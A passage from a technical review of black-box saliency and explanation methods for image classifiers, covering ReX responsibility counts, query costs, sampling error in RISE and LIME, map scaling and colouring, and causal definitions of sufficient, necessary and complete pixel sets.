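| Hidden regions, without the flip condition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The flip condition requires the label to change when the region is hidden. The 2021 and 2026 papers both state it in the text but omit it from the pseudocode. A program written from the pseudocode alone would produce the last row of the table. The complete image keeps its label with nothing hidden, so k would be 0 for every region, all four regions would tie, and the search would stop at the first cut.

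A set of regions is necessary if hiding all of them, with everything else visible, changes the label. If a classifier is monotone, meaning it never loses the label when more of the original image becomes visible, a region's hidden count is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal necessary set that contains the region. In the example, the minimal necessary sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, so all three regions score 1/2. The same holds for the visible count, with sufficient sets in place of necessary ones.

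The two counts can therefore give opposite results for the same picture. If a classifier needs all four regions to keep the label, each region scores 1/4 by the visible count and 1 by the hidden count. If any one region is enough, each scores 1 by the visible count and 1/4 by the hidden count.

The definition and the procedure in the 2021 paper both count hidden parts, but the current program appears to count visible parts. The 2026 paper describes two rectangles that are sufficient only together and gives each a responsibility of 0.5. Counting hidden parts would give each a responsibility of 1, because hiding either one alone loses the label. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) also describes ReX as counting visible parts, with a responsibility of 1/5 when the smallest sufficient set has five parts.

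The code's documentation is consistent with this but doesn't settle the matter. According to ReX's *resp_maps* page, the function that computes responsibility takes one masked copy at a time, and the program updates its maps only from copies that keep the label. A program can count visible parts from one such copy, but checking the flip condition requires comparing it with a second copy that lost the label. The page doesn't give the formula.

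The visible count also suits ReX better, because ReX then extracts a sufficient set from the ranking, and C should rank first for that. Published descriptions differ, so anyone reporting responsibility values should state which count they used.

### How many queries it takes

Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of queries is of the order of

2^s · n · N,

where s is the number of parts in each cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of random starts. For s = 4, N = 20 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the product is about 16 million. The important feature is that n appears as a factor and not as an exponent, so doubling the number of pixels at most doubles the bound.

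The bound assumes the search continues everywhere down to single pixels, but a typical run is much shorter. If every cut were even and one part were sufficient each time, the parts would have about 12 pixels after six cuts and 3 after seven. Seven rounds of 14 queries come to 98 per start, or 1,960 for 20 starts, about a quarter of what RISE used on ResNet50. If the classification depends on several parts together, ReX uses more queries because it has to cut up each of them separately.

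The proof also seems to assume that each rectangle is split at most once per start. This fits the default setting, which refines a single combination. If the user keeps every combination that preserves the label, one rectangle can belong to several of them. ReX may then have to examine the same rectangle repeatedly with different other rectangles visible, and the number of queries could grow faster than the number of pixels.

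Explaining an object detector's output can take many more queries, because one image can contain many objects. Kelly and colleagues adapted ReX to the detector YOLO and counted an average of 2,071 queries for images with ten detected objects. A faster variant needed 271. It tests parts of all the objects in the same masked copy, and as soon as it finds a sufficient combination for an object, it discards that object's other parts. This can lead to odd results. In one photograph, the variant explained the label "person" with the person's foot, although the whole body was in view, because the foot was sufficient and the search stopped before testing alternatives such as the face.

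### Are the most responsible pixels in the most responsible regions?

ReX can only find pixels inside the rectangles it refines. Its efficiency therefore depends on the assumption that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible regions. Chockler and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that it can fail, especially for adversarial images, but write that they do not encounter such failures in practice. The 2021 paper calls the assumption "heuristically true" in its experiments. Neither paper reports how often it holds.

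A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose that a classifier keeps its label if it receives either of two things:

- a compact patch of 400 pixels in the upper-left rectangle
- four spots of 10 pixels, one in each rectangle, all of them visible.

Every pixel in the spots belongs to a minimal sufficient set of 40 pixels and has a responsibility of 1/40, while each pixel in the patch has only 1/400. But the upper-left rectangle is sufficient alone and gets a responsibility of 1, while the other three get 0. ReX therefore refines the upper-left rectangle and never searches the other three, which contain three quarters of the most responsible pixels. New random cuts help only if they split the patch or bring the spots together.

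Responsibility for pixels and responsibility for rectangles can differ because the first depends on the number of pixels in a set and the second on the number of rectangles, whatever their size. The two agree when the evidence is compact, such as when a wheel or a face determines the label. They are more likely to differ when a classifier relies on a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, such as a watermark or the noise of a particular camera. Anyone who suspects a fault of that kind shouldn't rely on ReX alone.

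ReX is also more easily misled by a single masked copy than RISE. RISE averages each pixel's score over thousands of copies, so one odd result has little effect. In ReX, a single copy that keeps the label by accident can give an irrelevant rectangle a responsibility of 1, and the rest of that start then searches the wrong part of the image. The plain fills that produced the label "ibex" with no part of the animal visible show that such accidents can be common with a poor baseline. Using 20 starts reduces the effect if the accidents differ from one cut to the next, but not if the baseline itself makes the label more likely.

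The closest thing to a direct test of the approximation uses Boolean formulas instead of images. A Boolean formula combines a few true-or-false variables, so a program can compute every variable's responsibility exactly. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) compares these exact values with the scores from several popular tools and from B-ReX, a variant of ReX for formulas. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of scores distribute importance identically. B-ReX came significantly closer to the exact values than all the other tools. This supports the general approach, but the variables in a formula have no position or neighbours, so the result cannot show whether important pixels cluster in real photographs.

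A similar test on images would be feasible at a coarse scale. A grid of 4 by 4 regions has 65,536 masks, about eight times as many as RISE used for one explanation of ResNet50. After querying the classifier on all of them, an observer could compute the exact responsibility of each of the 16 regions and check whether a search that starts with four large rectangles ranks the same regions highest.

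## From noisy scores to a ranking and a coloured map

After a program scores the pixels, it ranks them and draws the scores as a coloured map. Most methods choose their masks or cuts at random, so the scores already contain random error.

### Sampling error

Ordinary statistics gives the size of this error for RISE. Suppose a program uses 8,000 masks and each pixel is visible half of the time. Among the copies that show a certain pixel, let the class scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. About 4,000 copies show the pixel. If the program adds up their class scores and divides by their actual number, the standard error is

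0.3 / √4,000 ≈ 0.0047.

This is the typical distance between the pixel's score and the score it would get with unlimited masks.

The formula that Petsiuk and colleagues published has a larger error because it always divides by the expected number of copies, which is 4,000 here. Each mask contributes the class score if it shows the pixel and 0 if it doesn't. These contributions have a mean of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a mean square of 0.5 × (0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.17, so their variance is 0.17 − 0.25² = 0.1075. The standard error is

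√(0.1075 / 8,000) / 0.5 ≈ 0.0073.

The additional error comes from chance variation in how often a pixel appears. The number of appearances typically varies by about 45, or 1.1%, and a pixel visible 4,045 times gets a score about 0.0056 too high. Counting the appearances removes this error without further queries.

Whether the program ranks two pixels correctly depends on the error in the difference between their scores. If the pixels are far enough apart for the masks to show and hide them independently, that error is about 0.0047 when the program counts appearances and 0.0092 when it uses the published formula. With a true difference of 0.005, the program would misorder them in about 15% of runs with counting and 29% with the formula. With a true difference of 0.02, mistakes would be very rare with counting and would occur in about 1.5% of runs with the formula.

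Small errors in a pixel's score can move it a long way in the ranking. If the scores of all 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, an error of 0.0047 would move a pixel about 1,200 places. Halving the error takes four times as many masks.

These figures are approximate for real RISE runs, whose masks contain intermediate values. The masks also show and hide neighbouring pixels together, so the scores of neighbouring pixels have similar errors. The noise therefore appears as soft blobs that are easy to mistake for evidence, each about the size of a grid cell.

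### How much two runs differ

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 32,768 masks per run, about four times the usual number for ResNet50. They counted a photograph as converged if its three maps were all within a fixed distance of one another, and only 389 passed. This threshold is partly arbitrary because they set it at the most common distance, and a slightly looser one would probably have passed many more photographs.

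Comparing a run with itself can make the maps look more stable than they are. In the weather-model tests of *GeoXplain*, the self-correlation of RISE maps reached 1.00 at 1,024 masks, presumably because the reference was the final map of the same run. Maps from independent draws still correlated at only 0.68.

Averages over many images can also hide how much individual maps vary. When Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on ResNet50 by hiding the top-ranked pixels first, the average result varied by only 0.0005 over three runs. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that individual maps from several methods changed a lot with settings that users choose arbitrarily, but average accuracy scores did not reflect this. With LIME, a new random seed alone changed the explanation of a photograph of a matchstick.

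Measurements of LIME's stability vary widely. Tan and colleagues ran it with ten seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 top-ranked regions. With the default width and more than 2,000 queries, the average overlap (the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in either) was about 0.4. Two lists of 20 with this overlap share about 11 regions. But *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) found good agreement on the order of the top ten regions over ten runs on 100 photographs. LIME scored 0.889 on Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but different distance measures in the closeness weights may explain much of the contrast.

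The choice of regions matters too. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, changing only the regions. Some of the regions came from software that finds blocks of text.

| Regions | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 |
| SLIC | 0.79 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 |
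| Text boxes and a 4 by 4 grid | 0.84 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 |

They fitted LIME's formula without a penalty, so the cause here cannot be the one Tan and colleagues describe, in which the penalty dominates. Rankings became less stable as the number of regions grew, because the same queries had to determine more coefficients.

Stability alone is a poor reason to choose large regions, since a map with a single region would be perfectly stable but useless. In these documents, the classifier often relied on a small printed identification code instead of the content. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC regions, it ranked the code among the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, so someone who looked only at the top few regions would have missed the fault. Telnoff and colleagues explain that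 SLIC tends to merge the code with the background around it.

Most of the evidence for KernelSHAP comes from tabular data. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) explained one record 20 times with a budget of 200. Of the features that appeared in any explanation, 74% appeared in all 20. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) ran KernelSHAP and another Shapley estimator 50 times on each input. At a 5% error level, its statistical test failed to confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of inputs. A photograph with 60 regions may well be harder because KernelSHAP has to estimate more coefficients.

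Different methods can disagree even when runs of one method agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### How many queries an explanation needs

More queries reduce random error, but there is also a minimum below which no method can be reliable. Suppose that exactly k of an image's d regions matter and that every choice of k regions is equally likely. With C(d, k) possible choices, identifying the right one takes

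log₂ C(d, k) bits,

where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

Karakaya and Ercetin treat the explanation as a message that reaches the observer through the queries. Each query can convey only a limited number of bits, called the capacity. If the explanation requires more bits per query than the capacity, the probability of naming the wrong regions approaches 1 as the number of queries and the size of the problem grow together. This holds for any analysis of the results and any choice of masks, even if each mask depends on earlier answers. If the explanation requires fewer bits per query than the capacity, some method can make the probability of error approach 0.

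Their worked model assumes that a class score is the sum of the visible regions' coefficients plus random noise with a normal distribution. If the coefficients are normally distributed too, a query conveys

½ · log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits.

With a signal variance 100 times the noise variance, this is about 3.3 bits.

In the main experiment, 2 of 12 regions matter, so identifying the right pair out of 66 takes about 6 bits. Karakaya and Ercetin simulated the scores and analysed the same data in three ways. An exhaustive search, which fitted every pair and kept the best, began to succeed at about the number of queries the theory predicts. The Lasso, the sparse regression in the original LIME, needed more queries. Ordinary least squares on all 12 regions, which stands in for KernelSHAP, needed the most. Some failures with few queries are therefore due to the regression, because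 the scores already contained enough information to identify the pair.

Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial classifier whose score was the total brightness of the face plus noise. With 300 queries, the estimated map matched the true one well when there were few regions, but the match worsened rapidly as the number of regions approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this decline to the information limit, but part of it may be due to the regression, which has as many unknown coefficients as queries when there are 300 regions.

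The theory assumes one correct set of regions, and the worked model assumes that their effects add up. In the four-region example, A matters only together with B, and C is enough alone, so neither assumption holds. An ordinary classifier also always returns the same score for the same image, so the noise term has to represent everything the additive formula misses. When Karakaya and Ercetin simulated strong interactions between regions without random noise, both kinds of regression kept making errors.

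When each query reveals only whether the label changed, a simpler argument gives a minimum number of queries without any assumption about noise. After q queries there are at most 2^q possible records of answers, and each record can lead to only one conclusion. The observer therefore needs at least log₂ C(d, k) queries to distinguish C(d, k) possibilities.

Choosing 5 regions from a 7 by 7 grid gives C(49, 5) = 1,906,884 possibilities, or about 21 bits. Identifying the right choice takes at least 21 yes-or-no queries, and all of the methods use far more.

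The minimum number of queries is much higher for single pixels. Identifying an arbitrary 3% of 50,176 pixels (about 1,505) takes about 9,750 bits, and therefore at least that many yes-or-no queries. That is more than the 8,000 queries that RISE used on ResNet50 and about five times the estimate for a typical ReX run. Class scores can convey more per query. A score with two decimal places has 101 possible values and so conveys at most 6.7 bits, which would lower the minimum to about 1,460 queries. In practice the minimum would be much higher, because masked copies get some scores far more often than others.

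Black-box methods can use fewer queries because they assume that important pixels lie together. If the important pixels in a 224 by 224 image were known to form a single upright rectangle, there would be only about 635 million possibilities, and identifying the right one would take about 29 bits. RISE's grid cells, LIME's regions and ReX's rectangles all reflect similar assumptions. If a classifier relies on scattered pixels, these methods still produce a smooth map, with no indication that the assumption was false.

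### What sorting discards

A ranking keeps the order of the scores but not the distances between them. Four pixels from three imaginary photographs illustrate this.

| Photograph | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong pixels | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| One strong pixel | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Nearly flat | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

All three photographs give the ranking P, Q, R, S. In the first, importance drops sharply after the second pixel, and in the second, after the first pixel. In the third, the scores are nearly flat and every difference is smaller than the sampling error of 0.0047, so another run could easily give a different order. The ranking doesn't distinguish these cases, because sorting produces a complete order even when every difference is noise.

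Ties can also make a ranking arbitrary. LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score, but a ranking has to put one of them first. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order, which for pixels usually runs from the top left of the image to the bottom right. The top-ranked pixel may therefore be first only because it is in the top row of its region.

Anyone who publishes a ranking should include the scores. An observer can also repeat the run with new masks and treat pixels as tied if their order changes between runs.

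### Enlarging and smoothing

A method that scores a 7 by 7 grid measures only 49 numbers. To cover a 224 by 224 image, a program repeats each number over 32 by 32 pixels or interpolates between cell centres. Interpolation makes the map look much more detailed than the measurements. If one cell scores 0.9 and the next 0.1, the pixels halfway between their centres get 0.5, although no query tested those pixels separately.

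Smoothing averages each score with those around it, which reduces speckle but can change the order of the pixels. For example, if one pixel scores 0.9 and its eight neighbours score 0.1, averaging over the 3 by 3 square lowers the central score to about 0.19. The middle of a broad area that scores 0.4 throughout stays at 0.4, so it now ranks above the pixel that originally ranked first. A program that needs a ranking should normally use the scores from before smoothing.

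### Scaling each image to its own maximum

Before drawing, most programs convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1. The usual formula is min–max scaling,

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

This preserves the order but removes the size of the differences. If the four pixels are the whole image, the scores in the nearly flat photograph become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. P is now as hot as it is in the other two photographs, although its original score was only 0.003 above the lowest, compared with 0.79 in the others. When there is no real evidence, this kind of scaling spreads random error over the full colour range.

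The same can happen with different labels for one photograph. The tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained ImageNet Model using RISE*, for the DIANNA software library, draws five maps for a picture of a bee. The class scores are 0.92 for "bee", 0.04 for "cardoon", 0.016 for "fly", 0.007 for "dragonfly" and 0.005 for "garden spider". If a program scales each map to its own maximum, the hottest pixel for "garden spider" gets the same colour as the hottest pixel for "bee", although the score for "bee" is about 170 times as high. Printing the class score next to each map helps, but the colours still look equally strong.

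*Visual-TCAV* (2024) measured how the choice of scaling affects white-box maps that show where a network detects a concept. For one concept, activation on images that didn't contain it was 0.0001 with limits shared between images and 0.44 with separate min–max scaling for each image.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that detect damaged barley grains. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, they recommend using one scale for a whole set of maps, because scaling each map separately gives the maximum of every map the same shade even when the magnitudes differ drastically.

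RISE's neutral value differs between photographs, so a program should subtract each photograph's average class score over all masks from its map before putting RISE maps on a shared scale.

A single extreme pixel can also distort a whole map. Suppose the background scores 0.5 and the object 0.6. If one pixel scores 0.1, min–max scaling gives the background 0.8 and the object 1, so nearly the whole image looks hot. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes this fault in programs that use such maps to locate objects. If that pixel scores 1.0 instead, the background gets 0 and the object only 0.2, so the object looks cold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that a map with unclipped outliers can become uninformative.

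A common remedy is to lower every score above the 99th percentile to the value at that percentile. In a 224 by 224 image, about 500 pixels then share the hottest colour. This is harmless for a large object, but the sufficient set for the ladybug took up less than 1% of its image, so all its pixels could end up the same colour, hiding their ranking.

### Negative scores and colours

Anyone drawing the map must also decide how to show negative scores. Clipping them to 0 makes evidence against the label look the same as irrelevant background. Taking absolute values makes that evidence look like support for the label. For example, if a cat scores −0.4 for "dog" and a dog's face scores +0.4, both get the same colour.

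Absolute values are common in research. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) combines them with a cap at the 99th percentile. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and applies min–max scaling to every map before computing its evaluation measures. These steps make maps from different methods easier to compare, but the measures cannot show whether a method got the sign right.

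For signed scores, the colour scale should be neutral at zero. Tětková and colleagues use red for negative scores, white for zero and green for positive ones. RISE scores are never negative when the class scores are probabilities, so if some pixels are evidence against the label, min–max scaling gives the coldest colour to the strongest of that evidence. Irrelevant pixels then get an intermediate colour, and a reader may mistake them for moderately important ones.

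The colour scale affects which differences in score are visible. Brunke and colleagues use a perceptually uniform scale, in which equal steps in score look like roughly equal steps in colour. A rainbow scale can make a smooth change look like a sharp border where the hue changes. The number of colours also limits how much of the ranking a reader can recover from a picture. If an image file stores a map of 50,176 pixels in 256 shades, each shade covers an average of 196 pixels.

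### Cut-offs

To select pixels from a map, a program needs a cut-off, such as half of the maximum, the top 5% of pixels or LIME's usual five regions. A cut-off relative to the maximum selects at least one pixel whenever the maximum is positive, even if the map is nearly flat. A fixed share of pixels selects the same area whether the evidence is a small ladybug or a large bus.

The result also depends on whether the program applies the cut-off before or after scaling. In the four-region example, RISE gave A and B scores of 0.75, C a score of 1 and D a score of 0.625. A cut-off at half the maximum, 0.5, selects all four regions if applied to these original scores, including the irrelevant D. Min–max scaling changes the scores to 0.33 for A and B, 1 for C and 0 for D, and the same cut-off then selects only C.

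Lindl and colleagues compare versions of LIME at 20 cut-offs, from 0 to 95% of the largest coefficient. At each cut-off, they crop the image to the smallest rectangle that contains all the selected regions and query the classifier on the crop. This tests whether the selected part of the image is informative, but the rectangle can also include pixels that scored below the cut-off.

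## What makes a set of pixels a sufficient explanation

A cut-off selects pixels from a map, but the classifier may not return the same label when it receives only those pixels. Some researchers therefore define an explanation as a set of pixels that passes a test on the classifier. Their definitions differ mainly in how high the class score must stay and in what may replace the other pixels.

In the formulas below, L is the image's original label and S is a set of its pixels. label(S) is the label the classifier gives to a masked copy of the image in which only S is visible, and f(S) is that copy's class score for L.

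### One baseline

The weakest definition is the one that Chockler and colleagues use for ReX. S is an explanation if

label(S) = L, and label(T) ≠ L for every smaller part T of S.

The first condition makes S sufficient and the second makes it minimal. In the four-region example, {C} and {A, B} both qualify. Although {A, B} is larger, it is minimal because neither A nor B is sufficient alone.

The second condition covers every smaller part of S, including those that lack many pixels. With a monotone classifier, adding pixels to a part that keeps the label never loses it, so it would be enough to test removing each pixel on its own. Real classifiers can lose a label when more of the image appears, so every single-pixel removal from S may lose the label even though S contains a much smaller sufficient set. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) prove only that removing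 any single pixel from the sets their program finds loses the label.

Keeping the label can be a weak requirement. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a score of 0.60. Their very small sufficient set keeps the label, but with a score of only 0.04. When the scores of 1,000 classes sum to 1, a label can rank first with any score above 0.001.

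### When the explanation is empty

If the fully masked image already gets the label L, the empty set is sufficient, and since no set is smaller, it is the only explanation. Chockler and colleagues accept this result. Carter and colleagues' program returns no set in such cases. They regard a decision that the classifier makes even for an average input as a kind of default, which is hard to attribute to any part of the image.

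With a fixed-colour baseline, the fully masked image is the same for every input, and the classifier must give it some label. Every image with that label then has an empty explanation. This affects only one label, so it is much more serious for a classifier with two labels than for one with 1,000. For example, if the baseline is black and a tumour classifier labels a black scan "healthy", every scan it labels "healthy" has an empty explanation. Querying the classifier once with the fully masked image is enough to detect this.

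### A minimum score

A score requirement excludes sets like the one for the washbasin. Researchers have set it in three ways:

- Carter and colleagues require f(S) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed threshold. For handwritten digits they use 0.7.
- Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, require at least 90% of the original image's score.
- Kelly and Chockler require label(S) = L and a score of at least δ times the original, where the user chooses δ. They call such sets δ-confident.

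The complete washbasin image scores only 0.60, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 gives no explanation. The 90% rule requires a score of 0.54, and δ = 0.5 requires 0.30.

A relative threshold alone doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. With a 90% threshold, if the original image scores 0.30 for "cow", a masked copy needs a "cow" score of only 0.27. A copy that scores 0.28 for "cow" and 0.50 for "sheep" would pass with the wrong label. Kelly and Chockler avoid this by also requiring the masked copy to keep the original label. A fixed threshold above 0.5 also avoids it if the class scores add up to 1.

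A higher score requirement generally leads to larger sets. Shitole and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into 7 by 7 patches and searched for minimal sets under the 90% rule, using the VGG network. For 80% of the photographs, they found a set of ten patches or fewer, which is up to 20% of the image. The sets that ReX extracts average 3% to 5% of the image. The score requirement explains only part of this difference, because the classifiers also differ and a single patch covers 2% of the image.

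Sufficiency also depends on the classifier. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron that recognised digits about equally well, and found that a set of pixels sufficient for one was typically insufficient for the other. For the digit 4, the convolutional network needed only connected strokes from a small part of the digit, while the multilayer perceptron needed pixels from all over it.

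### Most fillings

Because sufficiency depends on the baseline, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, test a set against many random fillings. Let label(S, r) be the label when S keeps its original pixels and r fills the rest. S is an anchor if

P( label(S, r) = L ) ≥ 0.95,

where r is random. They call this probability the precision of the anchor. For images, they divide the picture into regions as LIME does, keep the regions in S, and superimpose another image on the others. If several sets qualify, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, which is the probability that a random altered copy contains it. This favours small sets.

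The program can't compute the exact precision, which is the share of fillings that keep the label, so it estimates it from samples and accepts a set when there is 95% confidence that the precision is at least 0.95. For a single set, 59 random fillings that all keep the label would be enough, because a set with a precision below 0.95 would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 times.

Precision is closely related to the RISE score. If the random filling shows or hides each remaining region with equal probability, the precision of a single region in the four-region example equals its RISE score. This is 0.75 for A and 1 for C, so C is an anchor and A is not. If the required precision were 0.7, A would also qualify because three quarters of the fillings also show B or C, even though A cannot produce the label alone.

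In one example, the network Inception labels a photograph "beagle", and the anchor consists of several parts of the dog. Inception still gave "beagle" a probability of more than 90% when other pictures replaced the rest of the photograph, including some that put the dog underwater, in the sky or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that legs, for example, matter less to the network than people would expect. They also admit that the replacements are quite unrealistic. *GANchors* (2019) makes the same criticism and uses a generative model to produce more natural ones. But the model may recreate the hidden evidence, which would make a set of pixels look sufficient when it isn't.

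### Every filling

The strictest definition allows no exceptions:

label(S, r) = L for every possible r, and no smaller part of S has this property.

Researchers who use formal logic call such a set an abductive explanation or a prime implicant. An implicant of a formula is a list of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if no condition can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Here the formula is "the classifier outputs L", and each condition fixes one pixel at its original value.

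A black-box observer can't verify this property by trying every filling, because even one hidden pixel has about 16.8 million possible colours. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) use a proof instead. They translate the classifier into a list of constraints and give it to a solver, a program that either finds a filling that changes the label or proves that none exists. They call the method model-agnostic because it works for any classifier that can be written as constraints. But writing the constraints for a neural network requires all its weights, so the method isn't black-box in the sense used here.

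Finding a minimal set then takes one pass over the pixels. The program tries to release them one at a time, and leaves a pixel free if the solver proves that the pixels still fixed guarantee the label. One pass is enough because this kind of sufficiency is monotone: if a set guarantees the label whatever the other pixels are, so does any set that contains it. Each step can be very slow, though, because it requires a proof about all possible inputs.

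Kelly and Chockler also describe a requirement that falls between testing the set with one baseline and testing it with every possible filling. The set must keep the label whichever of the other original pixels are visible, with the baseline replacing the rest. This adds nothing to the one-baseline test if the classifier is monotone, but for other classifiers it excludes sets that keep the label only when the rest of the image is hidden.

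A set that passes either of these stricter tests contains at least one minimal sufficient set for the single baseline, because that baseline is one of the cases tested. Kelly and Chockler reverse this inclusion in one of their lemmas. Suppose a classifier keeps its label if A is visible and either B is visible or D is hidden. With the single baseline, {A} is the only minimal sufficient set. When D is visible and B is hidden, A is not enough, so the stricter test gives {A, B}, which contains {A}.

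### Necessary and complete sets

A necessary set S changes the label when it is hidden from the full image:

label(all pixels except S) ≠ L.

The term "sufficient explanation" applies to the whole set of pixels, and individual pixels in it may be replaceable. Kelly and Chockler call a set complete if it is both sufficient and necessary, and they call a complete set a complete explanation if no smaller part of it is also complete.

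| Set | Shown alone | Hidden from the full image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Label kept | Label kept, because of A and B | Sufficient only |
| A, B | Label kept | Label kept, because of C | Sufficient only |
| A, C | Label kept | Label lost | Complete |
| B, C | Label kept | Label lost | Complete |

In the four-region example, neither of the two minimal sufficient sets, {C} and {A, B}, is necessary. The set {A, C} is complete, but C alone is enough to produce the label. A is included only because hiding it disables {A, B}.

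When a classifier is monotone, every necessary set shares at least one pixel with every sufficient set. If the two sets shared no pixels, hiding the necessary set would leave the sufficient set fully visible, and the label would not change. If a monotone classifier already gives the label to the fully masked image, no set of pixels is necessary, not even the whole image. Kelly and Chockler overlook this case when they write that necessary sets always exist.

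Carter and colleagues' program finds one sufficient set, hides it, and searches the remaining pixels for another, repeating this until the remaining pixels no longer reach the threshold. The union of these sets is therefore necessary for the decision. In the example, the program finds {C} and {A, B}, whose union is larger than it needs to be, since hiding only A and C would lose the label. The program also misses some alternatives because its sets never overlap. If {A, B} and {B, C} were each sufficient, it would report only one of them.

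Hiding a complete set produces a new label, which can show what distinguished the original one. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "colobus", a kind of monkey. When Kelly and Chockler hid the complete set, the label changed to "guenon", another monkey. They conclude that the network uses the muzzle to tell the two apart. Hiding the washbasin's complete set changed the label to "toilet seat".

The same paper defines 1-complete sets, which are complete and also reproduce the original class score exactly, or in practice to four decimal places. Across three networks and three image collections, sufficient sets from ReX's ranking averaged about 4% of the image, and 1-complete sets about 53%. For the washbasin, the 1-complete set covered 82%. The complete set scored 0.757, higher than the original 0.60, and the additional pixels brought the score back down. Many of the pixels in a 1-complete set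 therefore adjust the score and are not needed for the label.

### Causes and explanations

The causal definitions come from a theory that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed for causes in general. A causal model consists of variables and equations that link them. A context sets everything that the equations leave open. For an image classifier, the variables are the pixels and the label, and the context determines which picture the classifier receives. In the later version of the theory that Chockler and Halpern use, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

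1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing X would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

A standard example shows why testing for a cause may require holding other facts fixed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have stayed whole without her throw, so her throw counts as a cause. If the pixels of an image are independent of one another, holding such facts fixed makes no difference.

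For the complete image, the actual causes of the label are the minimal necessary sets of pixels. The definition behind ReX instead starts from the fully masked image, where the outcome is the missing label and the causes are sets of hidden pixels. Chockler and colleagues prove that these causes are exactly the minimal sufficient sets, as long as the fully masked image doesn't get the label.

Halpern defined an explanation separately from a cause, and relative to a range of contexts K. For images, K is a collection of pictures that the classifier might have received. X explains the outcome if:

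- Sufficiency: setting X produces the outcome in every context in K.
- Necessity: whenever X and the outcome occur together in K, some part of X belongs to an actual cause, which may also include facts outside X.
- Minimality: no smaller part of X meets both of these conditions.
- Possibility: X and the outcome occur together in at least one context in K.

In 2021, Mothilal and three co-authors used this definition to compare LIME and SHAP with methods that look for small input changes that alter the answer. Chockler and Halpern point out that Mothilal's group had changed the definition in two important ways. The group replaced the necessity clause with a stronger one, which requires the explanation to contain an entire actual cause, and fixed K as the set of all possible images.

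The stronger clause gives odd results when there are several sufficient reasons. Suppose three people can vote for a candidate, who needs only one vote. By Halpern's definition, any one vote explains the victory. Under the stronger clause, only all three votes together do, because when everyone votes for the candidate, changing fewer than three votes doesn't change the result. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example with a photograph of a cat. The ears and nose may be enough for the label, and so may the tail and hind paws, but under the stronger clause only a combination of all such sets would count as an explanation.

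In the four-region example, with K as all 16 maskings, Halpern's definition gives {C} and {A, B}. With the altered clause, it gives {A, C} and {B, C} instead, because hiding either {C} or {A, B} from the full image doesn't change the classification. These new sets are the complete ones, so the altered definition describes complete explanations rather than sufficient ones.

Chockler and Halpern also prove that Halpern's necessity clause is automatically true if the pixels are independent and some image would get a different label. This justifies the simpler definition behind ReX, which has no necessity clause.

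### Explaining "no tumour"

The choice of K matters most when the classifier's answer is that something is absent. A small area can explain the answer "tumour", but no small area can show that the whole brain is free of tumours. Chockler and Halpern argue that existing tools cannot explain such answers, because they extract explanations from a ranking of pixels and here every pixel is about equally important.

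A probabilistic version of the definition gives an explanation two measures of quality: α, the probability that the necessity clause holds when X and the outcome occur together, and β, the probability that setting X produces the outcome. This version allows absurd explanations if K represents the general population, because tumours are so rare. Almost every scan gets the answer "no tumour", so almost every scan in which a certain pixel has a certain value gets that answer too. One arbitrary pixel could therefore have both a high α and a high β.

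The proposed remedy is to keep the definition and choose K more carefully. K could contain only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, with α and β required to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. Another option is to include only contexts in which the unsuspicious areas have a neutral colour. This is closer to how a radiologist would point to the most suspicious spots and explain why they are harmless.

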